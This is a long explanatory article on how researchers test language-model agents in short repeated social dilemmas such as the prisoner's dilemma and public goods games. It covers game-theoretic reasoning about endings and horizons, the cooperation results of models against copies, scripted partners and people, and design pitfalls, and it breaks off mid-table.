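# Testing language-model agents as cooperative partners in short social dilemmas

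## What a short social dilemma tests

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Fishing crews that work the same waters face one, and so do flatmates who share a kitchen. Economists have long studied social dilemmas by paying people to play small games with the same structure. Recently, researchers have also had large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games, either in place of people or alongside them. Most of the games are short, often ten rounds.

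### The three games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave their LLM players the usual payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | player 0, partner 5 |
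| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so a player who wants points doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. In game theory, this means defection strictly dominates cooperation. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is also less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

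All this holds for a single play. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to a defection in later rounds, so cooperating may also become the selfish choice. How far this holds depends on what the players know about when the game will end. Repetition makes a large difference for LLMs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in single plays and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.

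The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with students, four players each receive 20 tokens per round. Each player keeps some and puts the rest into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ tokens, that player's income for the round is

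income = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, as in the worked example from CORE Econ, an open-access economics curriculum. The three contributors end the round with 24 tokens each, while the free-rider ends with 44.

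At every level of contribution, a player who contributes one more token gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Free-riding is best for the individual whenever each player's return per token is below 1, and full contribution is best for a group of four whenever that return is above one quarter. People respond to this incentive slowly. In Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games with fixed groups and no way to punish free-riders, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens over all rounds and 3.2 tokens in the last.

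In both of these games, the available payoffs are the same in every round, whatever happened before. In a shared-resource dilemma (economists call the resource a common-pool resource), overharvesting in one round reduces what can grow back for the next. For example, four fishers might share a pond of 80 fish, where the fish left after each round double in number, up to 80. If each fisher takes 10, 40 remain and the pond refills, so everyone can take 10 every round. If one fisher takes 20 instead, 30 remain and the pond recovers only to 60. That fisher gains 10 extra fish, but to bring the pond back to 80, all four must cut their combined next catch from 40 to 20, or 5 fish each.

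If nobody cuts back and everyone takes 10 from then on, the pond falls to 40 fish by the start of round three, and the third catch empties it. The collapse is irreversible because no later restraint can bring the fish back within the game. The fisher who overharvested finishes with 40 fish and the others with 30, whereas ten rounds of restraint would have given each of them 100.

### How a language model plays

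A language model only produces text, so researchers make it a player by placing it in a program that gives it observations, stores its memory and carries out its chosen actions. The model and program together form an LLM agent. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in FAIRGAME, a software framework for such experiments. At the start of each round, the program assembles a prompt from the rules of the game, any further description of the agent or its opponent, and a record of the earlier rounds. The program then interprets the model's reply as one of the permitted actions, calculates everyone's payoffs and adds the result to the record.

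The model does not change between rounds. It can use only what the prompt includes about its partner's past conduct, so the experimenter decides what the agent remembers. Huynh and colleagues included the full history. Tewolde and colleagues showed the last three rounds in their main experiments. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of two agents that can attack or hold back, each agent also receives its own earlier messages and written reasoning. People in a laboratory remember past rounds imperfectly, and the experimenter does not control what they remember, which already makes it hard to give people and agents the same game.

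An agent's replies to the same prompt can also vary. The model computes probabilities for each next word, and the program usually picks a word at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much these picks vary. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, set it to 0, which makes the model give its most likely answer nearly every time. At higher settings, an agent may cooperate in one run and defect in the next. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves, so researchers repeat the game. Huynh and colleagues ran each version of their public goods game ten times, and Ye and colleagues ran each version of their prisoner's dilemma thirty times.

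Treating thirty runs of one model as thirty people would be a mistake. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, compared models from the Qwen 2.5 family with published human data. Raising the temperature spread the models' choices more widely around one typical choice, but it did not reproduce the human mixture of people who reason or cooperate differently.

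The wording of a prompt can also affect cooperation, at least for some models. Akata and colleagues labelled the two options "F" and "J" to keep loaded words out of the choice. Ye and colleagues described an agent as a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and varied only the layout of that description. Switching between two of the layouts changed the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 76 percentage points and that of another model by 1 point. A cooperation rate therefore applies to a model in a particular program with a particular prompt, and a report that gives only the model's name is incomplete.

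### Rounds, episodes and horizons

A round is one occasion on which the players act. Some games, such as a simulated orchard in which players move about and pick fruit, run in small units of time called steps instead. An episode is one complete play from start to end. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma between two agents are one episode, and Ye and colleagues' thirty runs are thirty episodes.

The horizon is the maximum number of rounds in an episode, but an episode may end sooner. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, play ends as soon as either agent attacks, which can happen in the first round. Players also may not know the horizon. The same experiment has a fixed stopping rule, but the prompt describes the number of periods as unknown. Two studies that both report ten-round games can therefore differ in how long play lasts and in what the players know about the horizon.

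A horizon is short when the episode is too brief to show effects that need long histories, slow resource change or repeated learning. Ten rounds is a common figure for matrix games, whose payoffs fit in a table like the one above, but the threshold depends on the game. In the pond, the collapse takes three rounds to appear.

### Why researchers run these tests, and why they keep them short

Researchers run these tests mainly because LLM agents increasingly act alongside people and other agents. Huynh and colleagues point to recommendation systems, negotiation tools and multi-agent assistants; Tewolde and colleagues add commerce between agents, financial trading and diplomacy. In such settings, an agent can be very capable at its own task and still leave everyone worse off. Ordinary capability tests are poor at revealing this. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks that concerned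 several agents acting together among the hundreds that three popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026.

Some researchers instead use LLMs as stand-ins for human subjects. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives scale as the attraction, since an experimenter can simulate more participants than would be easy to recruit. A stand-in has to behave like a person, faults included, but a good partner does not have to, and people who free-ride by round ten are a doubtful standard for one. Both purposes require comparing models with humans, but the same result can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for the other.

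Experimenters keep episodes short partly to limit cost. Each agent needs at least one call to the model per round, so thirty episodes with two agents take at least 600 calls at ten rounds each and at least 30,000 at 500 rounds each. Prompts also grow with episode length. An agent that sees the full history reads 45 records of past rounds over a ten-round episode and 124,750 over a 500-round one. Showing only recent rounds avoids this growth but changes what the agent remembers. Even at modest episode lengths, Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions and chose their six models partly to keep the expense feasible.

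People play more slowly than models and expect payment. Fehr and Gächter's sessions, each with two ten-round games, took about two hours, and their 112 subjects earned an average of $34. CORE Econ's classroom exercise, *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, is faster, allowing 5 to 10 minutes for ten rounds, plus 10 to 15 for the instructions. Even at that pace, 500 rounds would take roughly four to eight hours, and few people would still be thinking about the payoffs by the end.

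A third consideration is the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Matrix games rarely exceed it, because a past round fits on one line, but models may not make good use of a long record. Tewolde and colleagues found more cooperation with shorter histories in one part of their study, where agents met new partners each round and saw those partners' past conduct. They guessed that the models may handle long histories badly.

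Habit probably plays a part too. Ten rounds was an established length in human experiments, and researchers who want to compare a model with existing human data have to copy the original design. Teo did this, matching his agents to 96 people in St. Gallen who had played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose own games ran for up to 500 rounds, reports that most earlier tests of LLMs in repeated games used no more than ten.

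These are good practical reasons, but they have no bearing on how long it takes to find out what kind of cooperator an agent is. An agent might cooperate in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner who does the same. It may cooperate whatever happens, or it may copy its partner's last move and would have retaliated at once against a defection. The record would be the same in both cases, with 30 points for each side. Similarly, if the pond game stops after two rounds, the pond still holds fish and the fisher who overharvested has 30 to the others' 20, so greed looks like competent play.

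Even when a short game is long enough to distinguish two kinds of player, the usual summary figure, the average contribution across all rounds, may hide the difference. In Teo's comparison, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average at every size he tried. A human group and a model group could therefore have the same ten-round average even though one group's contributions fell and the other's did not.

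## Deciding what the test should show and who plays with whom

Suppose LLM agents contribute more than people did in a ten-round public goods game. A researcher might conclude that groups of agents reach better outcomes than groups of people, that an agent would make a good partner for a person, or that it has a lasting tendency to cooperate. Someone looking for a stand-in for human subjects would conclude that the agent failed as a substitute, because it did not behave as people do. Each of these four claims needs its own comparison.

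| Claim | Comparison it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of agents reach better outcomes than groups of people | All-agent groups and all-human groups in the same game | The human groups earn as much or more |
| An agent is a good partner for a person | People playing with the agent and people playing with other people | Pairs that include the agent earn less, or people do best by exploiting it |
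| An agent behaves as people do | Agents and people facing the same partners and the same changes to the game | People change their play when the game changes and the agent does not |
| An agent has a lasting tendency to cooperate | One agent with different partners, prompts and game lengths | Its cooperation disappears when one of these changes |

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* separates two of these claims. Five small open models each played 100 rounds under two conditions. In one, the agent kept the same partner throughout, and in the other, the prompt stated that the partner would change. The human data came from an earlier experiment, in which 92 people had a fixed partner and 96 had changing ones.

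People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in only 28.5% with changing partners. This makes sense, because nobody can punish a defector who has moved on to someone else. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi rose from 28% to 50%.

Qwen finished the fixed-partner game with 300 points, the most that both players can earn at once, while people averaged 212. Qwen agents reached better outcomes than pairs of people, and clearly did not behave like them. No person played with Qwen, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether it would be a good partner for a person.

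The change in cooperation rate between conditions is a better test of human likeness than the rate in either one. An agent that flipped a coin in every round would come within about 6 percentage points of the human rate with fixed partners, but would be more than 20 points off with changing partners.

The study is weak evidence about any particular model. The changing-partner condition only simulated a change of partner, by pairing the agent with another agent that had no memory. Each model also seems to have had only one 100-round run per condition. All five models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may respond quite differently to a change of partner.

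### Copies of the same model

In self-play, all players are copies of the same model. This design is useful in practice when one model will run on several sides of an interaction, as might happen if two firms built their purchasing agents on the same model. But self-play only measures how well copies cooperate with each other, and copies have an advantage that other partners lack.

Two copies of a model that see mirror-image prompts and always give their most likely answer will make the same choice in every round, because their first choices match and so their records stay identical. They can both cooperate or both defect, but neither can exploit the other. Some randomness in the replies will break this pattern, though the copies still share the same habits.

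The ten-round games that Akata and colleagues ran at temperature 0 fit this description. Each player got 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected, while a player who defected alone got 10 and the partner got nothing. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, defected in 90% of rounds against a copy of itself and scored 53. Nine defections and one cooperation add up to 53 points only if both players defected together nine times and cooperated together once.

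GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 each scored 80 against copies of themselves, which means they cooperated in all ten rounds. Self-play alone therefore shows no difference in how cooperative the two models were.

### Scripted partners

A scripted partner follows a fixed rule, so the experimenter knows what the agent is responding to and can give every model the same treatment. Akata and colleagues used three rules: always cooperate, always defect, and defect in the first round but cooperate afterwards. The table gives the points that three of the models they tested earned over ten rounds, followed by the partner's points.

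| Model | Copy of itself | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 0 / 100 | 72 / 82 |
| **GPT-4** | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 45 / 55 | 90 / 10 |
| **Claude 2** | 53 / 53 | 98 / 8 | 40 / 60 | 88 / 18 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 played very differently. Llama 2 never defected, so the partner that always defected earned 100 points against it. GPT-4 cooperated until its partner first defected, then defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner cooperated in all nine remaining rounds. In that game GPT-4 earned 90 points, but the pair earned only 100 in total, while Llama 2 and the same partner earned 154. Claude 2 exploited even the partner that always cooperated, which self-play could not have revealed.

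Akata and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern. When they stated in the prompt that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds. Changing the option labels, their order or the cover story did not end its refusal to forgive, but telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes did. GPT-4 then started cooperating again in round three, according to the earlier version of the paper. Its refusal was not necessarily a mistake, because constant defection is the standard prediction for selfish players in a game with a known last round.

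These three rules are extremes, and most partners fall somewhere between them. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used scripted partners that cooperated at random, each with a fixed probability from 0 to 100%. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now outdated, in games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. In the main experiment, the prompt showed the agent the last ten rounds.

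The three models had quite different profiles:

- Llama 2 almost always defected when the partner cooperated in up to 40% of rounds. It shifted sharply towards cooperation when the partner's rate reached 60 to 70%.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every partner except the one that always cooperated. With that partner it cooperated nearly all the time.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with hostile partners, but never reached full cooperation with friendly ones.

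Fontana and colleagues also scored the models on traits that successful strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to share. A nice player does not defect first, a retaliatory one immediately answers a defection with its own, and a forgiving one returns to cooperation afterwards. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, has all three traits. No model showed all three against any of its partners.

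Random partners have a serious drawback, however, because their moves do not depend on what the agent does. Defecting therefore gives the agent a higher payoff in every round, and an agent that cooperates is either being generous or misreading its partner. Either way, the test does not show whether the agent could build cooperation with a partner who responds to its moves.

The comparison with humans in the paper's title is also indirect. Fontana and colleagues compared models playing these random partners with people playing one another in published studies. The models may well have been nicer than people would have been, but showing this would require testing people with the same partners.

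One of their preliminary tests is relevant to the claim of a lasting tendency. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 settled into defection within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full record of the game, it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A ten-round game would have shown a sensible response to exploitation and missed the later reversal.

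This result also conflicts with the table above, where Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always defected. The two teams used different prompts and temperatures, and either could explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, Llama 2 cooperated with defectors in one setup and punished them in the other, so neither behavior is a lasting tendency of the model.

### Why always cooperating is not enough

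Qwen and its partner both cooperated in every round of their games in the small-model study, so Qwen's perfect score is as consistent with tit-for-tat as with unconditional cooperation.

The difference matters a great deal once a partner is willing to defect. In that study, mutual cooperation paid 3 points each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a player who defected alone got 4 while the other got 0. The totals over 100 rounds would be as follows:

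| Agent's rule | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | agent 300, partner 300 | agent 0, partner 400 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | agent 300, partner 300 | agent 99, partner 103 |

If the agent always cooperates, its partner earns 100 points more by defecting throughout than by cooperating throughout, and the pair earns 400 points instead of 600. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner earns almost 200 points less by defecting throughout than by cooperating throughout. Self-play produces only the left-hand column, where the two rules score the same.

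Whether the agent that always cooperates is a bad partner depends on whose points count. For a selfish player, it is the best possible partner. But an agent usually acts for someone, such as a customer or an employer, who bears the loss when another player exploits the agent. In a larger group, an agent that keeps contributing also makes free-riding easier. It therefore seems right to judge a partner by what both sides earn and by whether the other player gains from defecting against it.

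Some scores don't account for this problem. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses a "good-partner rating", the share of games in which a player cooperated at least as much as its partner. An agent that always cooperates gets a perfect rating, however often its partners defect. The paper also uses Eigenmoses, a rating that gives credit for cooperating with cooperators and for defecting against defectors, so an agent that never retaliates can't get full marks if some of its partners defect.

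LLM agents readily exploit each other when the two players differ. *FAIRGAME* (2025) gave agents either a selfish or a cooperative personality and had them play a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalties instead of points. In mixed pairs, the selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones, which ended with higher penalties. This shows how agents behave when prompted to be selfish, but measuring how often people would take advantage of an agent requires human players.

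### People and agents in the same game

Mixed groups, in which people and agents play together, are the only direct way to measure partnership. Akata and colleagues ran such an experiment with 195 people recruited online. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game. The researchers told them that their partner might be a human or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. Some people played with ordinary GPT-4, and others with a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own.

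In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 made predictions first, but people's scores did not differ detectably between the two versions. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. Since nobody played with another person, the experiment cannot show whether either version was a better or worse partner than a human.

People's guesses about their partner may have affected the result. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play three sets of 50 rounds each. They introduced the partner as a human in one set, a rule-based program in another and an LLM in the third, but the partner was always GPT-4 Turbo. People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the supposed LLM.

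If beliefs can shift cooperation by 6 percentage points, some of the extra cooperation with Akata and colleagues' predicting version may have come from people who thought they were playing with a human. To measure the agent's conduct, an experimenter has to hold constant what people believe about it. If the aim is to learn how the agent will perform in use, the experimenter should describe it to participants as its future users will know it.

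However, the 6-point difference is not firmly established. It came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed human and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. The 15 women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the supposed LLM. The paper also says in one place that the order of the three sets was random, but in another that the supposed human came third. If the supposed human always came last, practice or fatigue could account for part of the difference.

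Labels made little difference in a larger group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a public goods game with bots that the researchers had labelled as human or AI. Under both labels, average contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40 over ten rounds, differing by only a few tokens between labels. The bot's strategy also made little difference, whether it always contributed, adjusted to the others or free-rode. The feedback was anonymous and covered the whole group, so people probably could not tell what the bot had given. This would make both good and bad partners hard to recognise.

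Some mixed experiments are too small to support firm conclusions. Singh and colleagues had only ten people play against an LLM and scripted opponents. Their paper also contradicts itself on whether people or models adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy.

A test of partnership needs to compare people playing with a model to people playing with one another, as Anwar and Georgalos (2026) did in *Playing Against the Machine*. In their laboratory experiment, 180 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and 54 played with one another. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Each person played seven episodes, with an 80% chance of another round after each round, and GPT-5.2 started every episode with no memory of the previous ones. People who played with GPT-5.2 either could not chat with it, could chat before the first round of each episode, or could chat before every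 round. The human pairs could chat before every round.

With chat before every round, both players cooperated in 83.2% of rounds when a person was paired with GPT-5.2 and in 69.0% when two people were paired. Mutual cooperation gave the pair its highest total, so GPT-5.2 was the better partner on this measure. Part of the gap reflects how steadily GPT-5.2 itself cooperated. People cooperated only about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, and by the last three episodes that difference was no longer statistically significant.

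GPT-5.2 achieved this while cooperating only conditionally. Tit-for-tat described its play better than any other rule Anwar and Georgalos considered. When people defected in the games without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and it often kept defecting until the episode ended. GPT-5.2 may therefore show a milder form of GPT-4's refusal to forgive, although the games differ too much for a close comparison.

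GPT-5.2 probably needed to retaliate. Without chat, people cooperated with it in only 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them played most like constant defectors. Cooperation broke down in 64.3% of these episodes, and the person nearly always defected first. An agent that always cooperated would have lost heavily to these players. Anwar and Georgalos also cite earlier research on single games without communication, in which people expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person but felt less guilt about exploiting it.

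The comparison with human partners has some gaps. The people who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster and had 120 seconds to chat before every round, while the human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. The longer window allowed for delays in the model's replies, but it may also have given people more time to reach an agreement. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 is a better or worse partner than a person when partners cannot talk.

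High cooperation also made people's strategies hard to identify, because unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat lead to different choices only after someone has defected. With chat before every round, just 16.1% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection. The estimates for that condition suggest that 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, against 15% with a human partner, while tit-for-tat accounted for 40% of people with a human partner and nobody with GPT-5.2. If these estimates are right, people reciprocate with each other but simply trust the machine. An experimenter could get more informative rounds by having the partner defect at a planned point, though that partner would then be partly scripted.

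## Setting how the game ends and what players are told

In Anwar and Georgalos's games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, while Akata and colleagues' games lasted exactly ten rounds. Whether cooperation makes sense for two selfish players who reason carefully depends on this difference. An experimenter therefore has to choose an ending, tell people and agents the same thing about it, and judge their play by the theory for that ending.

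### Why selfish players defect when they know the last round

Suppose two selfish players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with Ye and colleagues' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. We can work out what they will do by starting with round ten.

Nothing comes after round ten, so neither player can be rewarded or punished for what they do in it. Round ten has the same incentives as a single play, so both players defect.

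In round nine, both players can foresee that they will both defect in round ten, whatever they do now. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, call the threat to retaliate in the last round hollow for this reason. Round nine therefore has the same incentives as a single play, and both players defect. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends with 10 points, instead of the 30 each would have earned if both had cooperated in every round.

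Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and they call the spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones unravelling. The argument works for any known length, so a 500-round game unravels just like a ten-round one. It also works for the public goods game, where giving nothing is best for the individual in any single round.

The argument assumes that both players are selfish, and that each is sure the other is selfish, can follow the reasoning, and is equally sure in return. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32. So an agent that defects from the start plays well only if its partner would have defected too.

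### When an uncertain end makes cooperation possible

If there is a fixed chance δ of another round after each one, players never know which round is the last, so they cannot use backward induction. Whether cooperation can be in a player's interest depends on how large δ is.

Let both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Counting the current round, a game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) more rounds on average. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

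3/(1 − δ) points.

A player who defects now gets 5 points in this round and 1 point in each later round, of which there are δ/(1 − δ) on average. That player can expect

5 + δ/(1 − δ) points.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At the 80% continuation probability used by Anwar and Georgalos, cooperating would be worth 15 points and defecting 9 with these payoffs. The retaliation is credible because, once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

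In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoff for defecting alone and the payoff for mutual defection. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 20 if no one contributes. A lone free-rider earns 44 if the others contribute fully. The threshold for permanent retaliation is therefore (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), which is also 0.5.

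Passing the threshold makes cooperation a possible rational outcome but not the only one, because two players who both expect defection will still defect at any δ. A stricter condition is that grim trigger must do at least as well as constant defection for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play either. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a δ of at least 0.6. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) cites several experiments in which human cooperation rates tracked this stricter condition.

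A random ending no longer keeps cooperation from unravelling if the players know an upper limit on the number of rounds. If a game can end at any time but never goes past round 15, anyone who reaches round 15 knows it is the last. Both players would defect there, and cooperation would unravel backward through the earlier rounds. Programs that run LLM agents often set a maximum number of rounds to limit cost, and it is easy to overlook that mentioning this maximum in the prompt gives the players a known upper limit.

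### Why selfish players might cooperate anyway

People cooperate quite often in games with a known end, perhaps because they care about others or don't reason that far ahead. But *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that even selfish players who reason perfectly may cooperate if they have a small doubt about each other.

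Suppose a player thinks the partner is either committed to tit-for-tat, with probability *p*, or defects in every round. The player could cooperate in round one, copy the partner's previous move in rounds two to nine, and defect in round ten. Compared with defecting throughout, this plan earns 18 points more against tit-for-tat (32 instead of 14) and 1 point less against a constant defector (9 instead of 10). It is better whenever *p* is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a two-round game, *p* would have to be above 1/3.

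This calculation oversimplifies the selfish partner, who also has reason to cooperate. An early defection would show that the partner is not committed to tit-for-tat, and cooperation would end. Each selfish player therefore gains by imitating a tit-for-tat player until near the end, when little future cooperation is left to protect. In the full argument, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt but not on the length of the game, so selfish players cooperate most of the time if the game is long enough.

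Even selfish people have a reason to cooperate more or less depending on what they believe about their partner. Cooperation in the early rounds of a ten-round game therefore does not show that a player is generous or has failed to reason ahead.

Milchtaich and Weiss offer a different explanation, in which cooperating gradually makes players care about each other. In one version of their model, each round of unbroken cooperation shifts some weight from a player's own payoff to the group's average payoff. With the payoffs used here, a player who defects on a cooperator in round ten gets 5 points but lowers the pair's average from 3 to 2.5. Cooperating in round ten is worthwhile if the player puts at most a fifth of the weight on their own payoff. The weight would get that low if it fell by about 16% in each earlier round.

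Players who cooperate only to protect their reputation should defect in the last round, whereas players who have come to care about their partner may not. GPT-4 cooperated with its copy in all ten rounds of Akata and colleagues' game, so reputation alone cannot explain its play. But this doesn't show that it cared about its partner, since an agent that ignores the round number would also have cooperated in every round.

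### How people respond to different endings

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared known and random endings in games with the same short expected length. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in Dal Bó's games cooperated less when they knew the number of rounds, in the first round as well as the last. The theory also predicts less cooperation when the ending is known, although people in those games still cooperated more than it predicts.

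However, random endings give experimenters little control over how long games last. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average, but a quarter of games stop after one round and only 13% go beyond seven. Fréchette and Yuksel tested three alternatives that guarantee at least four rounds and, under certain assumptions, keep the formal incentives the same. In their experiment, 192 New York University students each played twelve games with payoffs that set the cooperation threshold at 0.29, then six with a threshold of 0.86. The continuation probability was 0.75, so mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the first twelve games. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of each game.

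| Ending | How it worked | Cooperation possible in equilibrium | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random ending** | 75% chance of another round after each one | 75% | 20% |
| **Blocks of four** | Players finished four rounds before learning whether the game had already ended, and earned nothing for rounds after the end | 61% | 18% |
| **Shrinking payoffs, then random ending** | Four certain rounds, each worth 25% less than the one before, then a 75% chance of each further round | 53% | 25% |
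| **Shrinking payoffs, then a final choice** | Four certain rounds as above, then one choice between grim trigger and constant defection, with payoffs standing in for the rest of the game | 68% | 18% |

Under every ending, people cooperated much less when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. But in the version with a final choice, unlike the others, cooperation fell quickly over the first four rounds, as it does in games with a known end. By the last three of the twelve games, people's final choice was almost unrelated to how their partner had behaved. Under the other three endings, people were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both players had cooperated in round one than if only the partner had defected. With the final choice, the difference was 3 points.

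Players could have used the final choice to reward earlier cooperation, but they mostly didn't, so the four rounds before it became a short game with a known end. A researcher who looked only at first-round cooperation would have missed this, because the rate of 68% is close to that under an ordinary random ending.

Longer games don't automatically bring more cooperation, even when the balance between immediate gain and later loss stays the same. Games with shrinking payoffs followed by a random ending lasted seven rounds on average instead of four, yet people opened with cooperation less often. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that 26% of people defected unconditionally in these games, compared with 14% under the ordinary random ending.

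In tests of LLM agents, the block method yields at least four rounds of choices from every game. But it reduced first-round cooperation by 14 points among people, so it would be wrong to compare agents who played in blocks with people who didn't. Random differences in game length can also influence people, who were somewhat more likely to cooperate in the first round after a long game than after a short one. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier games can't react this way. Fréchette and Yuksel used the same random sequences for each of their methods, and an experimenter can likewise give people and agents the same sequences.

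All of these games had separate rounds, but Bigoni and colleagues let people change their action about six times a second, which made play nearly continuous. Their experiment had 240 participants, mostly students in Bologna. In the four main conditions, each person played 23 games, which lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds or a random time that averaged 20 or 60 seconds. The table gives the average share of time that people spent cooperating.

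| Expected duration | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| **20 seconds** | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| **60 seconds** | 65.5% | 66.9% |

In the short games, a known end produced more cooperation, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. In the long games, the type of ending made no detectable difference. People who knew when the game would end did defect in the closing seconds, but defection did not spread to earlier parts of the game, and it began later as they gained practice.

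Bigoni and colleagues point out that continuous play has no last round from which cooperation could unravel. A defector also gains little before the partner reacts, on average after about a second and a half. This explains why a known end did so little harm, but not why a random end was worse.

They attribute the second result to people learning from the points they earn. Some of the random games were so short that a defector could take advantage of a cooperator for much of the game. They estimate that defecting on someone who retaliates earned 0.48 points a second in the short random games and 0.14 in the short games with a known end, while mutual cooperation earned 1 point a second in both. Cooperation was still the better choice against such a partner in the random games, but its advantage was smaller and harder to notice. In a further condition, people played games of the same varying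 lengths but knew each length in advance. Comparing the three short conditions suggested that unpredictability slowed the growth of cooperation more than variation in length did.

We therefore cannot assume that a random end always makes people more cooperative. Games that run in small steps, such as the simulated orchard, may be more like Bigoni and colleagues' games than like a ten-round matrix game, at least if players can respond to a defection within a few steps. If so, the ending should matter less, but this has to be checked in each game.

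### How language models respond

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models a version of Dal Bó's experiment. Each session had 24 agents, four copies of each model, and the prompt described each agent as a UCLA undergraduate in a paid study. Some sessions had a fixed, announced number of rounds. In others, a die roll decided whether play continued. The table shows the share of cooperative choices. The human figures are from Dal Bó's original study.

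| Expected length | People, random end | People, known end | Models, random end | Models, known end |
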